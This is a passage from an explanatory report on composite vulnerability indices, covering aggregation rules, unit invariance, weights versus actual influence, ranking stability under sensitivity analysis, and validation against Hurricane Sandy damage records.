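- Worst-dimension rule: the highest of x₁, x₂, …

The arithmetic mean assumes a constant rate of exchange between indicators. With equal weights, a fall of 0.1 on one indicator always cancels a rise of 0.1 on another, however bad the second already is. Savelberg and colleagues suggest that index designers should look for ways to represent "taboo trade-offs", which are exchanges that people consider morally wrong, such as lives for money.

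With equal weights, the product and the geometric mean always rank places identically, since the geometric mean is a root of the product. But the ratios between scores differ, which matters if an algorithm multiplies benefits by the score. Under min-max, C's score is 1.4 times B's with the geometric mean and 2.8 times B's with the product.

Researchers often recommend a geometric mean because it limits how much a good value on one indicator can compensate for a bad value on another, but it does this only when higher values are better. Suppose one place has values of 0.5 and 0.5 and another has 0.9 and 0.1. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but their geometric means are 0.5 and 0.3. If the values measure health and income, the uneven place ranks as worse off because its high value compensates less for its low one. This is why the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development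 Index to a geometric mean in 2010. If the values measure vulnerability, the uneven place ranks as safer, because its one good value offsets more of the bad one than it would under an arithmetic mean.

A designer who wants severe problems to count for more on a vulnerability scale can subtract each value from 1, take the geometric mean of the results, and subtract that mean from 1. The even place then scores 0.5 and the uneven place 0.7.

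A further problem appears when the four districts' min-max scores are combined with a geometric mean, which gives 0.518 for C, 0.368 for B and zero for both A and D. A has the highest poverty rate in the table but still scores zero, because a zero on any indicator makes the geometric mean zero. Its figures for pensioners and households without a car are both 10 per cent, and min-max turns them into zeros only because they are the lowest in the table. If a fifth district with 5 per cent on all three indicators joined, A's score would rise from zero to 0.389 and D's to 0.369. The zeros are therefore an artefact of the rescaling, and A would lose its funding for reasons unrelated to conditions there.

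A common remedy is to rescale to a range of 1 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. This removes the zeros, but the floor of 1 is arbitrary. D's geometric mean is 2.8 times A's with a floor of 1, but only 1.4 times with a floor of 10.

The worst-dimension rule scores each place only on its worst value, so better values on other indicators can't compensate. Under min-max rescaling, A, B and C all score 1, because each has the highest value on one indicator, and D scores 0.833. The rule can't separate the top three, and with 16 indicators it could leave 16 places tied at the top. Each score also depends on a single estimate, which is risky when that estimate comes from a small sample.

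Outranking methods compare places in pairs, so the indicators don't need to be put on a common scale. In the simplest version, a place beats another if it is worse off on indicators that hold more than half the total weight. B beats C because it has more poverty and more pensioners. B also beats A and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A, so the order is B, C, D, A. Each indicator counts with its full weight however large the gap between two places, so a huge lead on one indicator can't make up for losing on the other two.

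The drawback is that small and large differences count the same. D beats A partly because 15 per cent of its households have no car, compared with 10 per cent in A. A's poverty rate is 40 per cent and D's is 10 per cent, but that much larger difference gives A only one vote. More elaborate methods, such as the ELECTRE family that Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, let a designer set one threshold below which a difference doesn't count and another above which a single bad value blocks the verdict. Pairwise comparisons can also go in a circle, with one place beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. The method then needs an extra rule to produce a ranking.

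### Flood vulnerability on the Korean coast

*Assessment of Aggregation Frameworks for Composite Indicators in Measuring Flood Vulnerability* (Choi, 2019) tested several of these rules on 73 coastal districts in South Korea. Each district had three components, each built from two indicators and rescaled from 1 to 100: exposure (rainfall and storm surge), sensitivity (vulnerable residents and infrastructure), and coping (emergency facilities and river improvements). Choi weighted the components equally and compared adding them with multiplying them.

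District 2611 had the highest possible sensitivity (100), moderate exposure (44.3) and the lowest possible lack of coping (1). It ranked 35th with the additive form and 62nd with the multiplicative one. District 3114 had middling values on all three (24, 42 and 39.5) and moved from 54th to 20th.

Choi prefers the multiplicative form, arguing that a district should rank high because all its components are bad, not because one is extreme. This makes sense for exposure, since a town that water can't reach is not vulnerable to floods, however many older people live there. It makes less sense for indicators such as poverty and age, because a poor household can be at risk even if everyone in it is young. Multiplying is therefore most justified where harm requires all the components together.

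As a check, Choi counted flood damage reports from 2013 to 2017. The ten districts that ranked highest under the preferred form averaged 6.4 reports, compared with 5.2 for the other 63. This is weak support for that form, since the difference is small and Choi doesn't give the average for the additive form's top ten.

The study also compared two ways of handling coping. In the additive form, subtracting coping gives the same ranking as adding its reverse, lack of coping, but in the multiplicative form, dividing by coping gives a different ranking from multiplying by lack of coping. District 5011, which had the lowest coping score, 1, ranked first when Choi divided by coping but 30th when he multiplied by lack of coping. Dividing by 1 instead of 10 makes the result ten times larger before the cube root, even though the two scores are close on the 100-point scale.

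### Rankings that survive a change of units

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful Environmental Indices*, asked which rules for combining indicators keep the same ranking when the indicators' units change. They showed that if each indicator has a true zero and its own unit, then under mild conditions (such as no sudden jumps in the score), only the weighted geometric mean and rules that always rank places identically to it do so.

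The raw percentages for the four districts illustrate the result. Their arithmetic means rank the districts C, A, B, D. If car ownership is expressed per thousand households instead of per hundred, its values become ten times larger and the order changes to C, D, B, A. The geometric means give C, B, A, D in both cases, because the change of unit multiplies every district's geometric mean by the cube root of 10. In an arithmetic mean, the change multiplies only one of the terms being added, which has the same effect as changing that indicator's weight. The effect would be extreme in the ADI if the Atlas recorded home values in millions of dollars and left income in dollars, since income would then determine nearly the whole ranking.

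Logarithms show why no other rule works. Changing an indicator's unit adds the same amount to the logarithm of every place's value on it. If a certain rise in one logarithm exactly offsets a certain fall in another for some place, the same must be true from every starting point, because a change of units can move that place to any other starting point without affecting the ranking. The logarithms therefore trade off at a constant rate, so the score must be a weighted sum of logarithms, which ranks places exactly as a weighted geometric mean does.

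The result depends on each indicator having a true zero. Ebert and Welsch found that if the zero is arbitrary as well as the unit, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, rescaling can change any ranking except one that follows a single indicator and ignores the rest. If all the indicators share one unit, more ways of combining them give rankings that rescaling doesn't change, including the arithmetic mean.

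None of this rules out adding up rescaled indicators. Min-max and z-scores cancel the units, so a place gets the same value whether income is in dollars or cents. But its score then depends on which other places are in the data, which is how a fifth district could reorder the first four. A geometric mean of raw values doesn't have that problem. The result doesn't support a geometric mean of min-max values, though, because min-max replaces the true zero with the lowest value in the table.

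It also does not cover a switch from counting households without a car to counting households with one, which reverses the indicator instead of changing its unit, as with coping in the Korean study. Some raw values are also zero. Many tracts have no mobile homes, so a geometric mean that included raw mobile-home shares would give those tracts a vulnerability score of zero however poor their residents were.

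## Stated weights and actual influence

In an additive index, stated weights set how rescaled indicators trade off against each other. With weights of 0.4 for poverty and 0.2 for lack of a car, a 0.1 increase in the poverty indicator raises the score as much as a 0.2 increase in the lack-of-a-car indicator. These weights don't guarantee that poverty has twice as much influence on which places score high, though people tend to read them that way.

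In the four-district example, each indicator has a stated weight of one third. Yet with min-max values, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.47 for households without a car, 0.12 for residents over 65 and 0.05 for poverty. The squared correlation is the share of the score's variation that a straight-line relationship with the indicator accounts for. Poverty's correlation with the score is negative, so poorer districts tend to score as slightly less vulnerable. Four districts are too few to support a statistical conclusion, but the same mismatch between weights and influence can occur with thousands.

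### Measuring influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure the influence of an indicator x on a score y as:

actual influence = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

Here Var is the variance, and E[y | x] is the average score of places that share a given value of x. For poverty, the calculation groups places by poverty rate, replaces each place's score with its group's average, and divides the variance of those averages by the variance of the original scores. An influence of 0.8 means that the variance of scores among places with the same poverty rate is, on average, a fifth of the overall variance. If the relationship is a straight line, the formula gives the squared correlation. Paruolo and colleagues also fit curves, because the relationship often isn't linear.

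An indicator's influence depends partly on how widely it varies. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who averages three uncorrelated measures of staff performance, one with a variance of 7 and two with a variance of 1. Although the weights are equal, the first measure has an influence of 0.778 and the others 0.016 each. Z-scores remove this problem by giving every indicator the same variance, whereas min-max scaling usually leaves the variances unequal.

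Z-scores don't remove the effect of correlation, however. Suppose an index adds three standardised indicators with equal weights. The first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both.

- Variance of the total: 1 + 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.8) = 4.6
- Covariance of the first indicator with the total: 1 + 0.8 = 1.8
- Influence of the first indicator, and likewise the second: 1.8² / 4.6 = 0.70
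- Influence of the third indicator: 1² / 4.6 = 0.22

The first two indicators each have more than three times the influence of the third. The three figures add up to more than 1 because the measure counts the variation shared by the first two indicators toward both.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, separate the influence an indicator shares with the others from the influence it has alone. They predict each indicator from the others, keep the part they can't predict, and calculate how much of the score's variance that part explains. In the example, the second indicator predicts 64 per cent of the first one's variance. The remaining 0.36 explains only 0.36 / 4.6 = 0.08 of the score's variance, so most of the first indicator's influence of 0.70 comes from variation it shares with the second. None of the third indicator's influence of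 0.22 is shared. The first indicator therefore predicts a place's score better, but dropping the third would change the scores more.

### Influence in published rankings

Paruolo and colleagues compared weights with influence in six indices. The table shows pairs of indicators or themes from three of them.

| Index | Indicator or theme | Stated weight | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per person | 0.33 | 0.84 |
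| Human Development Index, 2009 | School and university enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, 2008 | Staff-student ratio | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | about two thirds |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world | 0.29 | less than 0.10 |

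The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.81. Countries therefore rank in much the same order on each, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". By contrast, some themes in the Sustainable Society Index have negative correlations with one another, as low as −0.62, so they partly cancel out when added.

Unequal weights are hard to compare with influence. When indicators are standardised and uncorrelated, influence is proportional to the square of the weight, so doubling the weight quadruples the influence. Paruolo and colleagues compare ratios of weights directly with ratios of influence, so they would find a mismatch even in this ideal case. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, take a doubled weight to mean four times the contribution to variance. Because "twice as important" has no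 agreed statistical meaning, the clearest evidence comes from indices whose designers gave components equal weights.

The Good Country Index, which rates what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world, weights its seven components equally, at 14.3 per cent each. Becker and colleagues rescaled the components' influences on the index to add up to 100 per cent and found that culture had 23.5 per cent and international peace and security only 1.7 per cent. Countries that did well on peace and security tended to do worse on the other components. A similar imbalance can arise among equally weighted criteria in a language model's training reward.

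### Solving for the weights

A designer who wants a particular pattern of influence can work backwards. For standardised indicators and straight-line relationships, Paruolo and colleagues give the solution:

weights ∝ R⁻¹g

R is the table of correlations between the indicators, R⁻¹ is its inverse, and g lists the square roots of the target influences. The designer then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the worked example, equal influence requires weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, which give each of the three indicators an influence of 0.47.

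If the designer wants the first indicator to have twice the influence of each of the others, the formula gives weights of 0.73, −0.16 and 0.43. The negative weight would make a place look less vulnerable when it has more of a hardship, which no designer of a vulnerability index could defend. Setting the second weight to zero instead doesn't achieve the target, because the second indicator's correlation with the first would still give it 0.8² = 0.64 times the first's influence. Without negative weights, the first can have at most 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 times the influence of the second.

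Real indices often run into this limit. Paruolo and colleagues tried to match influence to stated importance in five additive indices and needed negative weights in four. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, although it started with the largest mismatch. The match required raising the weight of its "sustainable world" theme from 0.29 to 0.41 and cutting that of resource use to 0.16.

The Resource Governance Index rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its designers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each, but reporting had 30 per cent of the total influence and safeguards, one of the other three, had 28 per cent. Becker and colleagues used a numerical search that also handles curved relationships to find weights that would produce the implied 40 and 20 per cent. Reporting needed a weight of 1.30 and safeguards −0.46. When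 they allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting, but safeguards still had 26 per cent of the influence. South Africa fell 31 places under those weights.

The five indicators in a European index of how well landscapes retain water are only weakly correlated. Equal weights gave slope three times the influence of groundwater storage, but a search found weights between 0.10 and 0.29 that gave all five indicators the same influence.

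Even where a solution exists, equal influence isn't always a sensible goal. If two correlated indicators both measure low income, reducing their combined weight avoids counting the same hardship twice. If one measures poverty and the other disability, a place with high rates of both may have two problems, and an index should arguably count both in full. The correlation table is the same in either case, so the designer has to use knowledge of the subject to decide.

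### Ways of setting weights

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, review eight ways of setting weights and find two basic difficulties. Setting weights from data alone conflicts with David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to matter, and basing them on opinions imposes some people's values on others who disagree.

When indicators are weighted equally, a subject with more indicators counts for more, as with the themes of the CDC index. In *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance*, 57 of the 166 equally weighted indicators concern the environment, so the environment gets 34 per cent of the weight.

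Equal weights can also imply strange trade-offs between components. The Human Development Index used to average health, education and the logarithm of income with equal weights. Decancq and Lugo calculate that an extra year of life expectancy then counted as much as nearly $7,000 of annual income per person in Belgium, but only about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The formula thus put a lower dollar value on a year of life in the poorer country, though its designers presumably didn't believe it was worth less there.

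Statistical methods for setting weights make different assumptions. In the three-indicator example, the first principal component would split all the weight between the two correlated indicators and give the third none. This treats a hardship as more important if it tends to occur alongside others. Decancq and Lugo object that people build multidimensional indices because some important things are not closely related. Another method gives more weight to rarer hardships, on the theory that people feel a hardship more strongly when most of their neighbours don't share it. A third gives each place the weights most favourable to it. If each of the four districts could choose the weights that made it look most vulnerable, A, B and C would all score 1, as they did under the worst-dimension rule.

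Designers can also base weights on a recorded harm. Price, Rigby and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Spatial Vulnerability Index for Environmental Health*, use health outcomes, including mortality data, to weight Australian indices for heat, cold and air pollution. This connects the weights to something people care about, unlike equal weights or principal components. But a hardship with little effect on the chosen outcomes gets little weight, even if it causes people to lose their homes or savings.

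*Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) criticises weights based on researchers' or survey respondents' opinions as arbitrary, but statistical weights also depend on someone's choice of method.

When designers consult experts, they often ask each one to divide 100 points among the indicators, then take the average or median. This hides disagreement among the experts, and the result depends on which experts were consulted. The question also doesn't match how the formula uses the answers. An expert who gives poverty 40 points is probably thinking of its overall importance, but an additive index uses the 40 to set how much a change in poverty counts against changes in other indicators. A better question would be how large a rise in the share of residents over 65 should count as much as a five-point rise in poverty.

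Reckien (2018), in *What is in an index?*, took expert priorities from a report on climate change in New York State. She counted the report's terms related to social vulnerability and used the counts as weights for an index of New York City. Poverty got a weight of 21, old age 13 and lack of a car 1. The weighted map showed much the same broad pattern as the unweighted one, but fewer areas counted as highly vulnerable.

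With her three weights, B would score 0.67, A 0.60, C 0.38 and D 0.32. A would move from last place to second, so an agency with money for two districts would fund A instead of C. The method is easy to check, but it assumes that the hardships a report discusses most matter most. A report might discuss poverty often simply because researchers have studied it more.

Designers can ask the public how much each dimension matters, as the OECD does for its Better Life Index. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes that people differ on what is important, which makes any single set of weights controversial. Averaging their answers gives the most influence to the majority's priorities. If most respondents own a car, they may underrate how much the lack of one matters in an evacuation. Economists can instead derive weights from explicit ethical principles,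 though people disagree about those too.

### Where the ranking changes

Since no method settles the weights, it helps to know which disagreements would change a decision. Let poverty in the four districts have weight p, and let the other two indicators share the rest equally, with (1 − p) / 2 each. Using the min-max values, the scores are:

- A: p
- B: 0.5p + 1.1(1 − p) / 2 = 0.55 − 0.05p
- C: 0.333p + 1.417(1 − p) / 2 = 0.708 − 0.375p
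- D: 1.083(1 − p) / 2 = 0.542 − 0.542p

Two districts swap places where their scores are equal:

- A and D: 1.542p = 0.542, so p = 0.351
- B and C: 0.325p = 0.1583, so p = 0.487
- A and C: 1.375p = 0.708, so p = 0.515
- A and B: 1.05p = 0.55, so p = 0.524

D stays below B and C at every value of p from 0 to 1.

| Weight on poverty | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.351 | C, B, D, A |
| 0.351 to 0.487 | C, B, A, D |
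| 0.487 to 0.515 | B, C, A, D |
| 0.515 to 0.524 | B, A, C, D |
| Above 0.524 | A, B, C, D |

With equal weights, p is 0.333, and a small increase lifts A out of last place. This doesn't affect an agency that can fund two districts, because C and B remain the top two until p reaches 0.515. An agency that can fund only one would switch from C to B at 0.487 and from B to A at 0.524. If its advisers all want a poverty weight between 0.2 and 0.4, their disagreement doesn't affect which district is funded, but if their preferred weights range from 0.45 to 0.55, it does.

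The other two indicators need not share the remaining weight equally. Every possible set of three weights is a point in a triangle, with each corner putting all the weight on one indicator. Any two districts tie where the differences between their values, multiplied by the weights, add up to zero. For A and C, the equation is:

0.667 × poverty weight − 0.417 × age weight − 1 × car weight = 0

This is a straight line across the triangle, with A ahead on one side and C on the other. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) calls such a boundary an "ordering exchange". The lines for all the pairs divide the triangle into regions within which the ranking stays the same. With more indicators, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

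*The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) explains that the weights that produce a given ranking form a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. So if two experts choose different weights that produce the same ranking, the average of their weights will produce it too. Auditors can also use the size of a region to measure how stable its ranking is.

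D can't rank first anywhere in the triangle, where all weights are zero or more. It beats B only if the weight on age is less than 0.9 times the weight on cars, but it beats C only if the weight on age is more than 1.8 times the weight on cars. Each of the other three districts ranks first under some weights.

The same is true of many places in real data. Decancq and Lugo describe a 1987 analysis, led by a different Becker, of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights, 134 of the areas could rank first and 150 could rank last, with 59 in both groups.

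## How much vulnerability rankings change, and how well they predict losses

The count of 134 metropolitan areas that could rank first comes from considering every possible set of weights, including many that no designer would defend. An agency needs to know how far places move in the rankings when designers switch between reasonable specifications. Uncertainty analysis measures those movements, and sensitivity analysis traces them to particular choices.

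### Recomputing a ranking many times

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques*, proposed that designers run both analyses while they are still building an index. The construction choices become uncertain inputs to a calculation, which works as follows:

1. The analyst lists each choice that a competent designer could make differently, along with the alternatives, such as min-max, z-scores and percentile ranks for the rescaling.
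2. The analyst gives each alternative a probability, often the same for all of them.
3. A program draws one alternative for every choice at random and computes the whole index.
4. It records each place's rank.
5. It repeats the draw and the calculation, usually a thousand times or more, which gives each place a spread of ranks.

Saba and Ash used much the same procedure to study survey error, but drew data values instead of construction choices. Because the program varies all the construction choices at once, it also finds combinations that shift a place's ranking more than any single change would.

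When there are only a few alternatives, an analyst can try every combination. For the four invented districts, the table shows every combination of rescaling method and poverty weight, which is either one third or 0.6. The other two indicators share the remaining weight equally.

| Rescaling | Weight on poverty | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C | Rank of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
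| Percentile rank | 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Min-max | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Percentile rank | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A common summary is the average shift in rank, which is the mean number of places districts move from a reference ranking. With the first row as the reference, changing only the rescaling gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and changing only the weights gives (3 + 0 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.5.

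The individual ranks are more useful for a decision. An agency that can fund two districts would fund B under all four specifications and D under none. Whether A or C gets the other grant depends on the weight given to poverty.

### Tracing the movement to a choice

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a result among the choices that cause it. The first-order index of a choice X for a result Y is:

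first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

This is the formula for an indicator's actual influence, applied to a construction choice. If the result is A's rank, its four values (4, 4, 1 and 2) have a variance of 1.6875. A's average rank is 4 with the lower weight on poverty and 1.5 with the higher one, and these two averages have a variance of 1.5625. The first-order index of the weights is therefore 1.5625 / 1.6875 = 0.93. For the rescaling, the averages are 2.5 and 3, so the index is 0.04.

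The two indices add up to 0.96. The remaining 0.04 comes from an interaction, since the rescaling changes A's rank only when poverty has the higher weight. The total-effect index includes such interactions:

total-effect index = E[Var(Y | all the other choices)] / Var(Y)

The total-effect index of a choice is the share of the total variance that remains, on average, when the other choices are held fixed. With min-max rescaling, changing the weights moves A between 4th and 1st place, a variance of 2.25. With percentile ranks, it moves A between 4th and 2nd, a variance of 1. These average 1.625, and the variance across all four combinations is 1.6875, so the total-effect index of the weights is 0.96. The index for the rescaling method is 0.07.

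A choice can have a first-order index of zero and still affect rankings. Suppose switching to percentile ranks raises a place by three positions under one set of weights and lowers it by three under another. The average rank is then the same for both rescaling methods, so the effect appears only in the total-effect index. Before dropping a choice from further testing, an analyst should therefore check that its total effect is close to zero.

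These results differ by district. The weights have a large effect on A's rank but none on B's. B ranks second with min-max rescaling and first with percentile ranks, whatever the weights, so the choice of rescaling explains all the variation in its rank. The results also depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. If the weight on poverty could vary only from 0.32 to 0.34, the weights would explain none of the variation in any district's rank.

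Huergo and Saisana (2006), in *Robustness Assessment for Composite Indicators*, phrase some results as conditional statements, which are easier for officials to use. One example is that France will not fall below sixth place if its expected number of PhD students is 7,200.

### How far vulnerability rankings move

The choice that most affects ranks depends on the type of index. Deductive indices, which add up their indicators without grouping them, are most sensitive to how the designer transforms the raw counts, for example into percentages of residents or numbers per square kilometre. Hierarchical indices are most sensitive to the weights. Inductive indices, which derive their weights from the data, are most sensitive to the indicator set and the map unit.

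*Uncertainty Analysis for a Social Vulnerability Index* (Tate, 2013) applied the Monte Carlo procedure to a hierarchical index. It varied the indicators, map scale, measurement error, transformation, normalisation and weights, and computed confidence limits for the ranks. The uncertainty was large, and the index was statistically biased in about a third of census tracts compared with the alternative configurations. The ranks were also less precise for more vulnerable tracts, which are the ones an agency would most want to find. One likely reason is that the least vulnerable tracts do well on nearly every indicator, while the most vulnerable are vulnerable for different reasons, such as poverty or old age, so their ranks depend more on the weights.

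In the Burkina Faso comparison, 75 per cent of communes moved by more than 100 places, the largest movements of any study here. Shuffling the communes at random would move about 51 per cent of them that far, and reversing the ranking would move 71 per cent. The result therefore suggests that the INFORM and SoVI rankings were partly the reverse of each other in this dataset.

The signs of the components are one possible cause. Savelberg and colleagues kept 15 principal components and set the direction of each according to the indicator that contributed most to it. If a less important indicator in the same component pointed the other way, a hardship could lower a commune's vulnerability score. The exact figures also deserve some caution, because Savelberg and colleagues report that ranks can differ by up to 200 positions but also describe communes moving from 225th or lower into the top 20,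 a change of at least 205 positions.

The two methods ranked different kinds of communes as most vulnerable. SoVI's top ten were mostly in three regions and had many displaced people, often after a combination of conflict, climate hazards and malnutrition. INFORM's top ten were spread across the country, and their scores came mostly from aid dependency, inequality and a group of indicators for other vulnerable people. Savelberg and colleagues note that the differences might be smaller in a more stable country.

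Reckien compared two vulnerability indices for New York City built from the same ten indicators, one additive and one based on principal components analysis. The additive index showed high vulnerability in the South and Central Bronx, Upper Manhattan and Central Brooklyn. The principal components index did not, and when the data were percentages, it showed high vulnerability in Midtown Manhattan instead.

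Reckien also computed each index twice, once with population densities (people per square kilometre) and once with percentages of residents. The tract scores on the unweighted additive index added up to 469 with densities and 985 with percentages. These totals reflect the overall level of the scores, so they can't show how many tracts changed rank. The broad pattern on the additive maps stayed similar, though some tracts went from low to medium or medium-high vulnerability.

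### Four indices in Virginia

Agencies often choose between finished indices that differ in many ways at once. *The shortfalls of vulnerability indexes for public health decision-making* (Sa and Frydenlund, 2023) compared four that officials could have used during the COVID-19 pandemic: the CDC index, a version of SoVI from FEMA, the Virginia health department's Health Opportunity Index (reversed so that high scores meant high vulnerability), and a COVID-19 index that Surgo Ventures had adapted from the CDC's.

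For each index, Sa and Frydenlund listed the 27 most vulnerable of Virginia's 133 counties and cities, about a fifth of the total. The last column below shows the result expected if each list of 27 had been drawn at random.

| Lists that include a locality | Localities | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 54 |
| One | 36 | 55 |
| Two | 27 | 21 |
| Three | 6 | 4 |
| All four | 0 | 0.2 |

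Sixty-nine localities were on at least one list, compared with about 79 under random selection, so the indices agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

Sa and Frydenlund describe the indices as generally in about 70 per cent agreement, but this counts the many localities that are on neither list, and two random lists would agree on 68 per cent of localities. The CDC and Virginia indices shared 14 of the 27 localities on each list, and the Surgo and FEMA indices shared 13. The other four pairs each shared three to five, fewer than the five to six expected by chance. The CDC and Surgo indices had only five localities in common, even though Surgo had started from the CDC's design.

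Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the indexes had different purposes. Surgo's concerned a respiratory disease, so it added data on health conditions and hospital capacity, while FEMA's concerned natural hazards. The comparison can't separate the effects of purpose from those of weights or rescaling, but it does show that an official who used whichever index was at hand would have made a consequential choice.

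### Rankings that hardly moved

Rankings from other composite scores have changed much less in similar tests. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (Bouka and Moulaye Ismail, 2026) ranks 185 economies by how fragile their container shipping links are. The index averages three dimensions: poor overall connections, weak links with individual partner countries, and dependence on a few ports. In 1,000 simulations that varied the weights, the data and the normalisation, the mean rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.997 and the lowest was 0.983.

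A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Despite the high correlations, the interval that contained 95 per cent of an economy's simulated ranks was 12 places wide on average and 37 at most. Singapore had one of the widest intervals, about 15 places either side of 43rd, because it has excellent connections but only one port, so its rank depends on how much the port dimension counts. Across all economies, the weights accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in ranks.

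Results were more mixed for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates how 135 countries govern artificial intelligence. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with 47 alternative sets of rankings. The top and bottom ranks were particularly stable, with Norway first and South Sudan last throughout their published intervals. Ranks in the middle varied more. China, ranked 42nd, had an interval of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, had an interval of 48th to 79th. Even near the top, Latvia's interval ran from 8th to 23rd.

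The published intervals also leave out the specifications that changed the ranking most, which used geometric means or the Copeland rule, a method that compares countries in pairs. The intervals cover only 15 models that use linear normalisation and arithmetic means, and they drop each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues justify the exclusion by saying that the remaining models match the assumptions behind their index. The intervals are a reasonable way to show how the chosen design behaves, but they are too narrow for a reader who doubts that good scores should compensate for bad ones.

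### What makes a ranking stable

Rankings tend to change less when the indicators are positively correlated. If one place is worse than another on every indicator, it ranks as more vulnerable under any positive weights and any rescaling that keeps the order of values. This is true of one pair of places in four when there are three unrelated indicators (2 × 1/2³), but of only about three pairs in 100,000 when there are 16. Positive correlations make such pairs much more common. In the shipping index, two of the three dimensions have a correlation of 0.96, so most changes in the weights have little effect. None of the four invented districts is worse than another on all three indicators, so their order changes easily.

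How many places a country moves when its score changes also depends on how close the other scores are. If 185 scores follow a bell curve, a change of one tenth of a standard deviation would move a country in the middle past about seven others, but a country two standard deviations above the mean past only one. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025) likewise reports greater fluctuation among mid-ranking areas, and adds that its exponential normalisation may amplify small differences in the middle of the scale.

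This pattern depends on how the data are distributed. In Tate's study, tract rankings became less certain as vulnerability rose, so an agency can't assume that the most vulnerable places will keep their ranks just because they are at one end of the list.

A ranking can also look stable because the analyst tried only mild changes. Bouka and Moulaye Ismail drew the weights from a distribution centred on one third with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so each weight usually stayed between roughly 0.21 and 0.45. Their simulations switched only between two forms of percentile ranking and always used an arithmetic mean. In separate tests, removing the port dimension lowered the rank correlation to 0.954, and switching to min-max lowered it to 0.971. Both correlations are still high, but the Burkina Faso comparison was a much harsher test because it changed the whole method of construction.

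### How a high correlation hides changes at the top

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of places. Suppose that in a ranking of 185 economies, the top ten swap places with the next ten. Each of the 20 economies moves by ten places, so the squared changes add up to 2,000. The formula gives:

ρ = 1 − 12,000 / 6,331,440 = 0.998

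If the ten top-ranked economies swapped places with the next ten, an agency with money for ten economies would replace its entire list. The rank correlation would still be slightly higher than the shipping index's average of 0.997, because it is calculated across all 185 economies and 165 of them would not have moved.

Bouka and Moulaye Ismail also checked directly how often economies stayed at either end of their ranking, which is more reliable than using the correlation. Seven economies, including the United States and China, were among the ten least vulnerable in every simulation. The two most vulnerable economies with complete data stayed among the ten most vulnerable in over 96 per cent of simulations. An agency that funds a fixed number of places needs to know how often the places near its cutoff stay on the funded list.

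### Stability and validity

A ranking is stable if it changes little when designers make different reasonable choices. It is valid if the places with higher scores are more vulnerable. A ranking can be stable without being valid. For example, the published Area Deprivation Index barely changes without 15 of its 17 measures, but only because they were not rescaled.

Reckien treats robustness as an indicator of quality and concludes that densities are better inputs than percentages, partly because different models gave more similar results with densities. But the results may be similar because the models all largely measure population density. The numbers of poor residents, older residents and children per square kilometre all rise where people live close together. Density can matter in a disaster, but agreement on density isn't evidence that the models identify the people least able to cope.

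Instability is stronger evidence, because if two specifications meant to measure the same thing give a place very different ranks, at least one of those ranks must be wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and Savelberg and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for deciding between INFORM and SoVI.

In *Evaluating social vulnerability indicators*, Spielman, Tuccillo and colleagues (2020) tested SoVI's validity without disaster outcomes, by checking whether the index responded to its inputs in the direction theory predicts. It often did not. For example, a rise in unemployment often lowered the vulnerability score. They caution against using the index in policy. A reversed sign is a serious fault because a hardship should not lower the vulnerability score, however little weight it gets.

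### Testing indices on Hurricane Sandy

The most direct way to choose between indices would be to see which one predicts what happens in a disaster. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019) did this for Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012, in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* They used survey data on conditions before the storm to compute SoVI, the CDC index and a hierarchical index with expert weights. They also sorted tracts into five groups with similar social profiles, which gives each tract a type instead of a score.

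They measured outcomes using FEMA records of who applied for help and what damage inspectors found. They kept only tracts in the flooded area with some recorded impact, which left between 608 and 1,084 tracts depending on the outcome. Their regressions allowed for maximum water depth and similarities between neighbouring tracts. The table shows whether tracts with higher vulnerability scores had more or less of each outcome, counting only results significant at the 0.01 level.

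| Outcome | SoVI | Expert-weighted index | CDC index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid applicants, relative to population | more | more | no clear link |
| Damaged homes, relative to all homes | more | more | less |
| Property loss, relative to median home value | no clear link | no clear link | less |
| Affected renters, relative to all renter households | no clear link | more | less |

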